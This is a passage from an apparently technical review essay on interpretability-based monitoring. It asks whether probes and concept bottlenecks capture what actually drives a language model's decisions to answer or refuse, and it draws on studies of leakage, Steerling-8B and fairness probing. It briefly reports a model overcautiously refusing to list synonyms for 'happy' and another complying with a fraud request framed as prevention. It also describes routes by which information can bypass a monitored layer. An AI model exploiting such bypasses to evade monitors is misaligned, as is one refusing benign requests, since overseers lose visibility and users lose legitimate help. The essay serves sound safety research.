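A monitor that tracks the model's decision to answer or refuse repeats the model's mistakes. Gemma 3 12B explained how people fabricate invoices after a user presented the question as fraud prevention, and Latent Guard missed the request at both the earlier and later positions. Gemma also refused to list synonyms for "happy" for a user who wanted to "murder" the word in an essay, and the later reading wrongly flagged the request. Llama 3 8B answered that request, and only the earlier reading flagged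 it.

A linear probe on the hidden states at the end of the request outperformed the text classifiers in two ways. On harmful requests with persuasive framing, its AUROC was 0.11 higher than that of the comparable classifier on sentence embeddings. With its threshold set only on harmless requests with alarming words, the share of harmful requests it caught was 47 percentage points higher than the share the models refused, and the text classifiers could not match this. But at that threshold it also flagged 59% of harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers. The study tested only two positions and fairly simple detectors, so a monitor that combines many positions might do better.

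These results make it less clear that a monitor should read the same information the model uses. An attacker who fools the model is likely to fool such a monitor too, so a developer worried about attacks may prefer an independent signal. But if the worry is that the model represents a request as harmful and complies anyway, the developer wants to see what drives the decision. Training a model to rely on a concept the monitor can read helps with this second problem, but makes the monitor somewhat less useful against attacks.

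### The architectural argument for linearity

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) makes the best theoretical case that a linear monitor can read the information the model uses. Transformers pass much of their information through linear maps. Attention multiplies the hidden state by a fixed matrix when it copies information between positions, and the final layer scores each possible next token with a weighted sum of its inputs.

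Suppose a later component obtains a feature by computing a weighted sum w·h of the hidden state h. Any two contexts with the same feature value must produce the same sum, so their hidden states can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. In every context, the component therefore receives information about the feature only along w, and a probe with weights w would read exactly what the component reads.

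This gives a guarantee for one narrow decision, whether a model prefers "Sorry" or "Sure" as its first token. That preference depends only on the difference between the two tokens' scores, which is a weighted sum of the values in the model's final hidden state after normalization. A monitor that computed the same sum would capture everything that affects the choice. But it would be measuring the decision just before the output, so it might add little to reading the output. A similar detector in the study by Mishra and colleagues, which used the probability that the reply opens with a refusal phrase, caught 31.4% of harmful requests, slightly fewer than the models refused.

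The theorem cannot show that everything a model uses is linear, because it defines a feature as something a weighted sum can recover. Layers also combine several weighted sums nonlinearly. In the three-number network, the units that compute the output read only two weighted sums, h2 + h3 and h2 − h3, with either sign. No threshold on either sum separates harmful from harmless requests. The concept becomes linear only after the units transform these sums and the next layer adds the results.

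Attention provides another nonlinear step. It sets how much one position draws on another by multiplying weighted sums from the two positions, and the exclusive-or pattern requires such a product. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem may not cover features that work through this routing.

Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer to do division modulo 97, with a small nonlinear network in place of its linear final layer. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached about 20%. In some training runs the model arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe also succeeded. Saurez and colleagues take these results as evidence that linear final layers force representations to be linear. But every layer of an ordinary transformer contains a multilayer perceptron, which is also nonlinear. The middle layers, where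 monitors usually sit, can therefore hold information that the next layer can use but a linear probe cannot read.

### The nonlinear representation dilemma

Causal tests should presumably allow for nonlinear encodings if models can use them, but the tests must restrict the encoding in some way. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that they become meaningless without such a restriction.

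They study a general form of the swap. A researcher first proposes an algorithm, such as "work out whether the request is harmful, and refuse if it is". The test then has four steps:

1. A reversible map translates the model's hidden state into new coordinates and assigns some of them to a variable in the algorithm, here harmfulness.
2. The researcher replaces those coordinates with their values from a run on another prompt.
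3. The map translates the result back into an ordinary hidden state, and the model finishes its run.
4. The researcher compares the output with what the algorithm would give after the same change to its variable.

A high rate of agreement is meant to show that the model implements the algorithm. The theorem says that if the map can be any reversible function, then for any algorithm and network that meet five conditions, some map gives perfect agreement. The set of possible inputs must be countable, as it is for text. Different inputs must produce different hidden states at every layer. Every output must be reachable from some hidden state at each layer. The network must have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. The network must also give the right answers on the task.

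A suitable map can work like a lookup table. Because each hidden state identifies its input, the map can determine which two prompts the researcher combined, calculate what the algorithm would output, and return a hidden state that makes the network produce that output. The network then passes the test even though the map did the calculation.

Sutter and colleagues showed that training can find such maps in practice. In their test sentences, one person gives something to another, and the model must name the recipient. With nonlinear maps, the proposed algorithm matched language models of every size they tried, and it matched untrained models with random weights 100% of the time. Linear maps came close to perfect agreement only when the model had finished training and could do the task.

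Restricting the maps to linear ones avoids this problem, but it assumes that the model encodes the variable linearly, so a negative result could mean that the assumption is wrong. Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to decide how complex a map should be. Testing on new data provides a partial check, because a map that captures something the model actually does should still work there, while one that memorized its training examples should fail. In their experiments, the maps failed on sentences with names that had not appeared in training.

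A developer can avoid this dilemma by testing whether anything other than the monitor's score can drive the model's decision. The developer holds the score fixed, copies the rest of the hidden state from a harmless run into a harmful one, and checks whether the decision changes. This doesn't require guessing how the model encodes the other information, because a linear swap of several dimensions can move information that no linear probe can read. In the three-number network, for example, copying h2 and h3 together from another run always reproduces that run's output. The mixed state may be one that no prompt would produce, so the result is most convincing when the swapped part is small and the same change in behaviour appears across many pairs of prompts.

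## Models trained to keep concepts in a readable place

Most of the experiments so far looked for a concept inside a finished model. A developer can instead build the concept in during training. One way is to add a loss that rewards a readable concept and leave the rest of the network unconstrained. The other is to force the output through a layer of concept scores, so that the model's answer depends only on those scores.

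### Adding a probe to the training loss

Zahorodnii (2025), in *Improving World Models Using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes*, trained a network to predict what happens next in Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird has to fly through gaps between pipes. The network did not see the screen. At each step it received 180 distance measurements, compressed into eight numbers, together with the bird's action, and it had to predict the next eight numbers. The total loss was

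L = L_pred + λ × Σ (w_k·h − f_k)²

L_pred measures the prediction error, h is the hidden state, f_k is the true value of a feature of the game, and w_k are the weights of a linear probe trained alongside the network. The constant λ sets how much the probe's errors add to the loss. The features in the loss were the bird's height, vertical speed and angle.

All three features were easier to read with λ = 64 than with λ = 0, and so were other features of the game that the loss did not include. Without the probe loss, those other features were no easier to read from a trained network than from an untrained one with random weights. The probe loss also improved predictions about as much as doubling the network's size would have. Training was more stable too, with 62.5% of 256-unit networks finishing without diverging, compared with 10% without the probe loss.

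Zahorodnii measured only readability and prediction, and did not intervene on the network to test whether it uses the bird's height. The network may predict better because it uses the height, which determines many of the distances. But the improvement could also be indirect, because the probe loss adjusts the same weights that produce the rest of the hidden state. It can improve those weights even if nothing later in the network reads the probe's directions.

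Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026), in *Cosine Misleads*, found what looks like an indirect effect of this kind in models that answer questions about images. These models produce several extra hidden states before answering and feed them back in as inputs. An added loss pulls each extra state towards a target, which is the vision component's output for the relevant part of the image. Zhang and colleagues trained five versions of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, then tampered with the extra states while the models answered V\*Bench, a set of 191 multiple-choice questions about details in cluttered pictures. In the table, similarity is the cosine between the extra states and their targets, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction.

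| Version | Similarity to target | Accuracy | Change when states set to zero | Change when states swapped with another question's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic added loss | 0.555 | 70.2% | −2.6 | +1.6 |
| Noise added to inputs in training | 0.556 | 71.7% | −2.6 | −0.5 |
| Added loss dropped partway | 0.464 | 69.6% | −1.1 | +2.1 |
| Two-stage targets | 0.777 | 57.1% | 0.0 | +2.1 |
| Three-stage targets | 0.769 | 57.1% | +2.1 | +2.6 |

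Their edits, which also included adding random noise, changed accuracy by at most 4.2 points, or eight questions, and that largest change was an improvement. The models had learned to produce the states that the loss trained them to produce, but their answers hardly depended on those states. A model can still attend to the image and the question, so it can work out the answer directly from them. Such a route from input to output is called a bypass because it avoids the place a monitor would read.

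A linear probe for the correct answer supports this reading. On the last of the extra states, it scored 33% to 36% for four of the five versions. Always choosing A would have scored 37%, because A is the right answer to 71 of the 191 questions. On the hidden state that produces the answer, the same kind of probe scored 49% to 69%.

Even so, the versions differed in accuracy by almost 15 points. Because the content of the extra states made so little difference, Zhang and colleagues conclude that the added loss affected the models mainly through the weights that all their computations share. However, the loss rewarded a match with an image region, not a readable labelled concept, and the evidence comes from one small model. Measuring only net accuracy would also hide changes that cancel out, where an edit corrects some answers and makes others wrong.

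### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model uses a concept encoder to turn the input into scores for a list of labelled concepts, and a label predictor to turn those scores into an output. For photographs of birds, the encoder might score "black wings" and "medium-sized", and the predictor would name the species. A model that screens requests could score "asks for working code" and "targets someone else's system", then decide whether to refuse. The full set of scores is enough for a monitor because the predictor receives only the scores, so a change to the hidden states that leaves every score the same cannot alter the decision.

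Developers can train the encoder and the predictor in three ways. In independent training, the predictor learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, the encoder learns first, and the predictor then learns from the encoder's scores. In joint training, both learn together from a weighted sum of the concept loss and the task loss. Joint training usually gives the most accurate outputs when the concept list is incomplete, because the task loss can shape the scores.

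A soft bottleneck passes on each concept's score as a probability or another continuous number, while a hard bottleneck passes on only yes or no. The guarantee starts to fail with soft bottlenecks, which most concept bottleneck models use.

Suppose the concept is "this request is harmful", and half of all requests, harmful or not, contain a particular phrase. The encoder gives these scores:

| | Without the phrase | With the phrase |
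|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Harmful request | 0.98 | 0.99 |

A monitor with a threshold of 0.5 identifies every harmful request correctly, but a predictor that writes attack code only when the score exceeds 0.985 is also acting on the phrase. The score contains everything that drives the decision, including this extra information about the phrase, which is called concept leakage. Yet anyone who sees 0.99 instead of 0.98 will take the difference for slightly more confidence that the request is harmful.

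### Predicting parity from irrelevant concepts

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage can occur even when the scores aren't trained for the task. They used images of handwritten digits, half odd and half even, and removed every 4 and 5. They then trained a concept encoder to give two scores, "is 4" and "is 5". The correct answer to both was always no, so the true concept labels contained no information about whether a digit was odd.

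After the encoder was frozen, a second network learned to predict parity from the two scores. It should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

The scores leak information because they reflect how far an image is from a boundary as well as which side it falls on. Two images can both be clearly classified as "not 4" and still have different "is 4" scores because one looks slightly more like a 4. The "is 4" score correlated at −0.72 with the direction along which the images varied most, and the "is 5" score correlated at −0.67. That direction alone predicts parity with 86% accuracy. The second network could therefore recover some of the image's overall shape from two scores that were meant to contain no information about it.

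Joint training can cause far more leakage. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues generated three independent random quantities and trained models to predict whether at least two were positive. The bottleneck had labelled scores for only the first two. When those two have the same sign, they determine the answer. Otherwise, it depends on the third. A network given the true labels for the first two had an AUROC of 0.875, the best possible from those labels. The jointly trained bottleneck had an AUROC of 0.999. Each of its two scores also predicted the sign of the third quantity with an AUROC of about 0.75, although the three quantities were independent.

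Mahinpei and colleagues added a third, unlabelled score to hold the missing information, but this did not solve the problem. The score did not consistently pick up the third quantity, and it sometimes contained information about the other two. They also tried concept whitening, which makes the concept scores uncorrelated, but the leakage persisted. Uncorrelated scores can still share information, as the exclusive-or pattern shows.

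A hard bottleneck, which passes on only yes-or-no scores, is safer because a score that is always correct contains nothing beyond its concept. But if the encoder makes mistakes, their pattern can carry other information. A long list of hard concepts can also reveal a lot about the input even when every score is correct, because 20 yes-or-no answers allow about a million combinations. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless hard concepts captured more about the digit images than they had expected.

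### Measuring leakage

Researchers distinguish two kinds of leakage. Let S_i be the score for concept C_i, and let Y be the output the model has to predict. Inter-concept leakage means that the score tells us more about another concept C_j than the true label does:

I(S_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j)

Task leakage means that it tells us more about the output:

I(S_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)

In the example with the phrase, the phrase's presence is independent of whether the request is harmful but can be read exactly from the score, so the inter-concept leakage is 1 bit. The score also determines the decision. As in the AND example, the label alone provides 0.311 of the decision's 0.811 bits, so the task leakage is the remaining 0.5 bits. In the parity experiment, the labels provide 0 bits, so an accuracy of 69% on a balanced task requires at least 0.11 bits of task leakage.

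These comparisons can understate the problem. A poor score may lose half a bit that its concept provides about the output and gain half a bit from somewhere else, in which case the two sides are equal and the leakage seems to be zero. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, avoid this by holding the concept labels fixed. For some other factor N, such as the colour of the background, they measure

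I(N; Z | C) / H(N)

Here Z is the whole layer of concept representations, C is the full set of concept labels, and H(N) is the uncertainty about N. The ratio is the share of that uncertainty that Z removes beyond what the labels explain. To estimate it, they train one classifier to predict N from the labels alone and another from the labels and Z, then compare the two classifiers' losses.

### Why the bottleneck doesn't limit information

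Almudévar and colleagues trace leakage to the concept loss. This loss trains each component of the layer, Z_i, to predict its concept, C_i, which raises their mutual information, I(Z_i; C_i), but it doesn't limit what else Z_i may contain. In the worst case, a component could encode the entire input and still have a perfect concept loss, because the concept would be recoverable from it.

A stricter version, the minimal concept bottleneck, adds a loss that makes each component predictable from its concept. For a yes-or-no concept, this loss pulls the component towards 3 when the answer is yes and towards −3 when it is no. The model also adds random noise to each component, so small differences among the yes cases are hard to exploit. In the phrase example, the added loss would push 0.98 and 0.99 towards the same value.

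The table compares an ordinary network, a standard bottleneck and the minimal version at its strictest setting. Leakage is the ratio above, in percent, averaged over factors that help with the task but are missing from the concept list.

| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary network | Leakage, standard bottleneck | Leakage, minimal | Task accuracy, standard bottleneck | Task accuracy, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
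| MPI3D (images of a robot arm) | 35.0 | 28.1 | 0.0 | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (computer-drawn shapes) | 45.5 | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 19.8 | 18.5 | 17.6 | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 91.1% | 88.7% |

On the three sets of photographs, the standard bottleneck leaked almost as much as a network with no concept training. On the two artificial datasets, the concepts provide little information about the task, so nearly all of the standard bottleneck's accuracy depended on leaked information. The standard bottleneck also retained information that was irrelevant to the task. On Shapes3D, the information it kept reduced uncertainty about the scene's orientation by 20.6%.

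When a bottleneck passes on only hard concept predictions, extra information can be decodable from the hidden layer without being available for the task prediction. On MPI3D, one such model still had a leakage of 28.2 in its hidden layer, but its task accuracy was 24.2%.

Low measured leakage does not prove that a bottleneck is tight either. At a mild setting on Shapes3D, the minimal version had a leakage of only 2.5 but identified the shape 100% of the time. At the next setting, accuracy dropped to 32.2%. The milder model presumably encoded the shape in its concept components, while the leakage measure tested only for floor and wall colours. A developer who measures leakage this way has to guess what might be leaking. Comparing the model's accuracy with the best accuracy possible from the true concept labels is a useful check that doesn't require this guess.

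### The case for leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake, because nobody can list every concept a realistic task requires, and a model confined to an incomplete list will be inaccurate and little used. In the paper's example, which uses the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 available concepts, an independently trained bottleneck with very little leakage named the right species 47.6% of the time.

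He compares it with a hybrid model that has a side channel, a set of unlabelled numbers that the label predictor also receives. With 500 such numbers alongside the 22 concept scores, accuracy was 73.3%. The concept scores were almost as good as before, with a mean AUROC of 0.937 compared with 0.939.

Leakage is benign, in Espinosa Zarlenga's definition, if each concept's representation divides into a concept part and a residual part that meet two conditions:

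- Sufficiency: the residuals contain everything about the output that the concepts leave out, so that I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C), where R stands for the residuals and X for the input.
- Localization: the concept part provides as much information about the output, given everything else in the layer, as the true concept does given the other concepts.

The second condition means that correcting a concept score changes the output in the way the concept should. Leaky models often fail at this. When Espinosa Zarlenga supplied the correct concept values, some of these models identified the species no more accurately than before. He therefore adds a loss that measures the output error when every concept score is set to its correct value. The hybrid model trained with this loss responded well to corrections, and so did an otherwise ordinary network trained with this loss but no concept loss. Minimizing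 the new loss provably gives sufficiency under certain assumptions, including that concepts are already localized. He suggests that localization arises because networks tend to learn the simplest solution available.

He also checked whether the predictor weighed concepts sensibly. For each species, he listed the five inputs with the largest weights in the hybrid model and in the independently trained one. On average, the two lists shared 4.31 entries, about as many as lists from two independently trained models that differed only in their random starting weights. Without the new loss, the overlap was 2.01.

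This is good evidence that a developer can make a model use a readable concept without closing every other route to the output. That may be enough for an expert who wants to correct a diagnosis. But monitoring requires more, and benign leakage is almost the opposite of what it needs. The sufficiency condition makes the residual hold as much information as possible about the output beyond what the concepts provide, and a monitor of the concept scores misses that information. The hybrid model's 26-point advantage in accuracy came from the side channel or from leakage in the scores. The comparison of weights doesn't show otherwise, because 500 small contributions can outweigh five large ones. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such explanations are partial, and points out that a non-leaky model with the same concepts would be less accurate and explain no more.

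### Steerling-8B

Modelling language takes far more concepts than identifying birds. Guide Labs built Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, around a library of more than 33,000 labelled concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes its training on about 1.35 trillion tokens. Steerling-8B fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64, whereas most language models generate one token at a time.

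Between the last transformer layer and the final layer, which scores the possible tokens, they inserted a concept module. It splits the hidden state h into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

The known part k is a weighted sum of directions, one for each labelled concept. The unknown part u is a similar sum over about 100,000 unlabelled concepts that the model learns for itself. The residual ε is what remains, h − k − u. Because the final layer is linear, each token's score is exactly the sum of the three parts' contributions.

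The sum is exact because the module calculates the residual by subtraction, so the final layer receives the original hidden state when the model runs normally. If the developers replaced the known-concept scores with random numbers, the residual would offset the change and the output would stay the same. The module divides the hidden state into parts without restricting what reaches the final layer. It influences the model through training, which makes Steerling-8B closer to a model with an added loss than to a strict bottleneck.

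Several parts of the training encourage the model to rely on the concepts. One loss trains the known-concept scores to match labels for each passage, and another trains the unknown part to reconstruct what the true labels leave out. The developers also randomly drop part of the residual so the model learns to predict tokens without it. Early in training, they usually give the final layer the true concepts instead of the predicted ones, which prevents the language loss from training the model to encode other information in the scores. By the end, the model uses only its own predictions, so it no longer has that protection.

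#### How much runs through the concepts

Madsen and colleagues measure the concepts' share of a prediction as

(|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|)

where each term is that part's contribution to a token's score. During the main training run, the share rose from 0.62 to 0.85. Further training, in which they dropped the residual more often, raised it to 0.876.

The share also tended to rise with computing power in their smaller models, but it is unclear whether the residual would disappear at a larger scale. A curve based on computing power alone levels off at 1.0, and its prediction of 0.915 for Steerling-8B was too high. A curve that treats model size and training data separately fits the smaller models better, but it levels off at 0.864, slightly below the share Steerling-8B reached.

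The share of 0.876 combines labelled and unlabelled concepts, so it does not mean that labelled concepts account for 87.6% of a prediction. A model could have the same share if most of its predictions ran through unlabelled concepts, and a monitor can learn little from those until somebody works out what they represent.

Concepts can also account for a large share of a score without deciding the outcome. Suppose "Sure" and "Sorry" each get 10 points from known concepts and 8 from unknown ones, and the residual adds half a point to "Sorry". The concepts account for all of the score of "Sure" and 97% of the score of "Sorry", but "Sorry" scores higher only because of the residual.

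Removing the residual would raise the share to 1 by construction. Madsen and colleagues tried this in a smaller model with about a billion parameters, but kept the residual because removing it reduced capability too much. Without the residual, the unknown part would still be a side channel. Madsen and colleagues train the known and unknown parts to be uncorrelated, which suits dividing up a linear score, but a harmful concept could survive in the unknown part in nonlinear form, as with linear erasure.

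Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven standard benchmarks, compared with 48.2% for LLaMA 2 7B and 60.0% for LLaMA 3 8B, both of which used more computing power. Steerling-8B can still pass any information through the residual, so these scores don't establish that restricting a model to readable concepts has little effect on performance.

### What happens before the bottleneck

If Steerling-8B had no residual and no unknown concepts, the labelled concepts would determine the score of every token at that step. They would still reveal little about how the 8 billion parameters below them produced those concepts.

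The three-number network could sit in the layers before such a module. It would combine h2 and h3 in a middle layer, produce the decision to write attack code, and pass on a final state in which the active concepts are "Python" and "network programming". These would correctly explain why the next word is "socket", but not why the model complied with the request, which may have been determined hundreds of tokens earlier. Madsen and colleagues claim to answer specific questions about a prediction, and say they do not claim that humans can understand the whole model.

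Attention can also carry information around the module, from the layers below it at one position to the same layers at the next. Only the chosen token has to pass through the module. A plan formed at the start of a reply could therefore guide the rest without appearing among the concept scores.

An experiment with Steerling-8B suggests that its lower layers were not closely tied to the concept module. Madsen and colleagues took the direction through which a concept influences the final layer and added it to the hidden states in earlier layers. If that direction represented the concept in every layer, the concept's score should have risen. After the main training run, about a third of the concepts they tested never became active, however strongly they added the direction. The module reads a concept with one set of weights and writes it with another, and ordinary training did not push the two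 to agree.

They then trained the model on examples in which they added a concept's direction to the hidden state and rewarded the model for activating that concept and using words associated with it. The strength of the intended concept in the generated text rose from 1.07 to 1.25 after this training, on a scale from 0 to 2. The concepts became more effective for steering the model's output, but like other steering results, this result doesn't show that the model ordinarily uses those directions.

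A developer who wanted the concepts to control more of the computation could move the bottleneck to an earlier layer. The bottleneck would have to cover every token position, and the later layers would have to use only the concept scores. The list of concepts would then have to include everything a reply depends on, down to the names and numbers in the user's request. Madsen and colleagues placed their bottleneck just before the output, after most of the computation has finished, and allowed about three unlabelled concepts for every labelled one. Even there, removing the residual degraded the model too much.

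## What fairness research found about group attributes that can be read from models

Concept bottlenecks are meant to make a model's answers depend on concepts that people can read. Fairness researchers, by contrast, usually want decisions not to depend on a person's sex or race. This has led them to test the same inference that monitoring relies on. They ask whether a model treats people differently because of a group attribute, such as sex, when a probe can read that attribute from its hidden states.

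Two criteria for the model's decisions come up throughout this work:

- Demographic parity: the model gives a positive decision to the same share of each group.
- Equalized odds: the model has the same recall and the same false-alarm rate in each group.

A gap on either criterion is the difference between groups, so a parity gap of 0.30 means one group's rate of positive decisions is 30 percentage points higher than the other's.

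### An adversary that stopped finding race

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained a small network in which an encoder turned each tweet into a list of numbers and a classifier used that list to predict whether the tweet was positive or negative. They used dialect as a stand-in for the author's race and balanced the data so that race and sentiment were uncorrelated. Even so, a separate classifier predicted race from the encoder's output with 64.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. When they made race and sentiment correlated in the training data, the accuracy rose to 73.5%.

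They tried to remove the information by adding an adversary, a classifier that learns to predict race from the encoder's output while the encoder learns to make it fail. The adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%, so race seemed to be gone. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier of the same design on the same tweets. It reached 56.0% accuracy, and 59.7% on 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training. The same happened with gender and age.

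The encoder only had to defeat the adversary it was trained against, which probably explains why a new classifier could succeed. A probe's score during joint training is therefore weak evidence of what other probes could find. Developers who train a probe together with a model should also test a fresh probe on new data.

Elazar and Goldberg suggest that classifiers trained on text probably base their decisions partly on such attributes. Their experiments do not establish this, because they never changed the racial information to see whether the predicted sentiment changed.

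### Race and sex in chest X-rays

Medical imaging provides a more direct test. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) showed in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* that neural networks can identify a patient's race from X-rays, which expert radiologists apparently cannot do. Race could also be read from the features of a network trained only to detect disease. They concluded that such models risk using race in their diagnoses.

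Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) questioned that step in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. They applied the same test to several networks, including some that had never been trained on X-rays. They froze each network, replaced its last layer and trained only the new layer to recognize race. The table shows how well the new layer distinguished each group from the others, measured by AUROC, on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays.

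| What the frozen network had learned from | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays of all patients, to detect disease | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| X-rays of White patients only, to detect disease | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Race was as readable from a network trained on photographs as from the disease detectors, even though the photograph network cannot have learned to use race for diagnosis. The X-rays contain the information, and general-purpose image features preserve it. A harm monitor needs the same comparison. If a probe reads harmfulness equally well from a model that has never learned to refuse, its accuracy on a refusal-trained model is no evidence that the training made that model use the concept.

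Glocker and colleagues explain how two tasks can share features without depending on each other. Suppose a model's hidden state has two numbers, x and y. The model diagnoses disease from x + y, and a probe reads race from x − y. Both use the same numbers, but changing x − y while holding x + y fixed never changes the diagnosis. Glocker and colleagues call a successful probe necessary but not sufficient evidence that a model uses the information. It is necessary only if the probe can read every form of the information that later layers can use.

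The researchers also looked for the cause of unequal error rates. The disease detector wrongly cleared 23% of Black patients who had some abnormality, compared with 20% of White patients. When they resampled the test set to balance race, age and the frequency of disease, both figures were 20%, so the difference had come from the mix of patients. Balancing did not remove the difference for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, where the model detected 72% of cases in Black patients and 78% in White patients. They found no strong evidence that the model used race, but warned that their methods could miss weak effects.

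A probe for race may also be detecting something else. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* studied ultrasound videos of the heart. Networks predicted age and sex accurately from the videos, including at other hospitals. They predicted race less accurately, apparently by using characteristics that differ between racial groups, and that accuracy did not hold at other hospitals.

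#### Removing sex and race

In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) compared 24 patient characteristics on 230,697 X-rays. They trained linear classifiers on the output of six frozen image models to detect ten findings, such as an enlarged heart. They then removed the part of the output that a linear function of one characteristic could explain, retrained the classifiers and recorded the loss in AUROC.

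| Characteristic | How well a linear probe reads it (AUROC) | Loss in diagnostic AUROC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

Heart failure was the least readable of the three but mattered most. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of a finding in patients with and without the characteristic, predicted the losses better than readability did. The strength of that association explained 51% of the variation in the losses. For the yes-or-no characteristics, adding readability explained less than one more percentage point.

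These results show that a linear classifier barely needs sex or race. They don't quite show that the original classifier didn't use them, because Kim and colleagues trained a new classifier after each removal, and it could make up for the loss by relying on correlated features. The removal was also only linear, so a small neural network could still read sex and race afterwards, with AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.91. However, when Kim and colleagues erased five of the characteristics with a nonlinear method, sex and race still mattered least.

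### Equal outcomes that depend on gender

The clearest case of an attribute that seems to be both readable and used comes from an attempt to make decisions fair. In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) trained networks on photographs of celebrities to predict labels such as "smiling" or "attractive". They added a loss that grew with the parity gap, weighted by a constant λ. This loss did not reward the network for making gender readable.

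The experiments covered 72 pairs of labels and protected attributes, with 12 values of λ for each pair. In 71 pairs, the protected attribute tended to become *more* linearly readable in the last layer as λ increased. When the label was "attractive" and the protected attribute was gender, a linear probe's accuracy at predicting gender rose by more than eight percentage points to 98%.

This makes sense if the network reaches parity by applying a different standard to each group, since it must then know which group a person belongs to. To test this, Lohaus and colleagues built a second network with two outputs, f for the label and g for gender, and combined them:

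F = f + a₁g + a₂

The decision is positive when F is above zero. Suppose g is 1 for men and 0 for women, a₁ = 2 and a₂ = −1. A man then needs f above −1, while a woman needs f above 1. A woman with f = 0.5 gets a negative decision, but would get a positive one if g were changed to 1 for the same photograph. Because f and g are both weighted sums of the last layer's numbers, F is too. An ordinary network with one output can therefore apply both thresholds without containing a visible rule about gender.

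With suitable values of a₁ and a₂, the combined network matched the fair network's decisions about as closely as a fair network retrained from a different random start did. The researchers then replaced each person's g with the median value for the other gender. This changed up to 30% of decisions in the fairest models, compared with about 7% from retraining alone. Few decisions changed for predicting "smiling", where training had reduced the parity gap only from 0.15 to 0.10.

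They made this swap in the two-output network, not in the fair network it imitates. Two models can agree on every ordinary input and still respond differently to an intervention, as the three-number network showed. For example, the fair network might adjust its decisions according to hairstyle without forming a single estimate of gender. Editing the fair network along its own gender direction would be a stronger test. Still, the rise in readability and the close match between the decisions both suggest that the fair network uses gender information.

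The legal question in the United States depends on the same distinction. A 1991 amendment to civil rights law prohibits different cutoff scores by race or sex in employment tests, even to correct an imbalance. Lohaus and colleagues argue that a network trained for parity may in effect do what the law forbids. It uses gender to equalize its decisions, so equal outcomes cannot show that a model ignores an attribute.

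### Two ways to make groups look alike

A developer can try to remove group information from the hidden states instead of penalizing unequal decisions. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, distinguish two versions of this goal. Marginal invariance means that hidden states have the same distribution in every group. Class-conditional invariance means that they have the same distribution across groups among people with the same true outcome. For example, the distribution for men who have a disease matches that for women who have it, and the same holds for men and women who do not.

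Each version guarantees one of the fairness criteria because the decision depends only on the hidden state. If the hidden states have the same distribution in both groups, so do the decisions, which is demographic parity. If the hidden states have the same distribution in both groups within each true outcome, so do the decisions, which is equalized odds.

The two criteria conflict when the outcome is more common in one group. Let π be the share of a group with the outcome. The share that gets a positive decision is then

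q = false-alarm rate + π × (recall − false-alarm rate)

Suppose a classifier has a recall of 0.8 and a false-alarm rate of 0.2 for both women and men, so it satisfies equalized odds. If 20% of women and 62% of men are actually positive (π), the classifier labels 32% of women and 57% of men as positive (q), so demographic parity fails. When π differs between the groups, both criteria can hold only if recall equals the false-alarm rate, which makes the classifier useless because it flags actual positives and negatives at the same rate.

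Parity also puts a floor under the number of mistakes. A classifier can give positive decisions to a share q of a group in which the true share is π only if its error rate e there is at least |q − π|. When q is the same in both groups,

e₀ + e₁ ≥ |q − π₀| + |q − π₁| ≥ |π₀ − π₁|

With shares of 0.20 and 0.62, the two error rates must add up to at least 42 percentage points.

#### The Dutch census and the X-rays

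Parikh and colleagues tested this in 1,800 runs on five datasets of personal records and 60 runs on chest X-rays. Their main method adjusts the hidden states until the groups' distributions overlap. They then trained new probes on held-out data, including logistic regression, decision trees and small neural networks, and reported the result from the probe that predicted the attribute best.

The table shows the averages for two datasets from which half of the women with a positive outcome had been removed. In the Dutch census data, the model predicts whether a person has a high-level occupation. In the X-rays, it detects edema, or fluid in the lungs. The protected attribute in both datasets is sex.

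| Data and training | Task AUROC | Sex probe AUROC | Sex probe AUROC within an outcome | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch, ordinary | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Dutch, marginal | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Dutch, class-conditional | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
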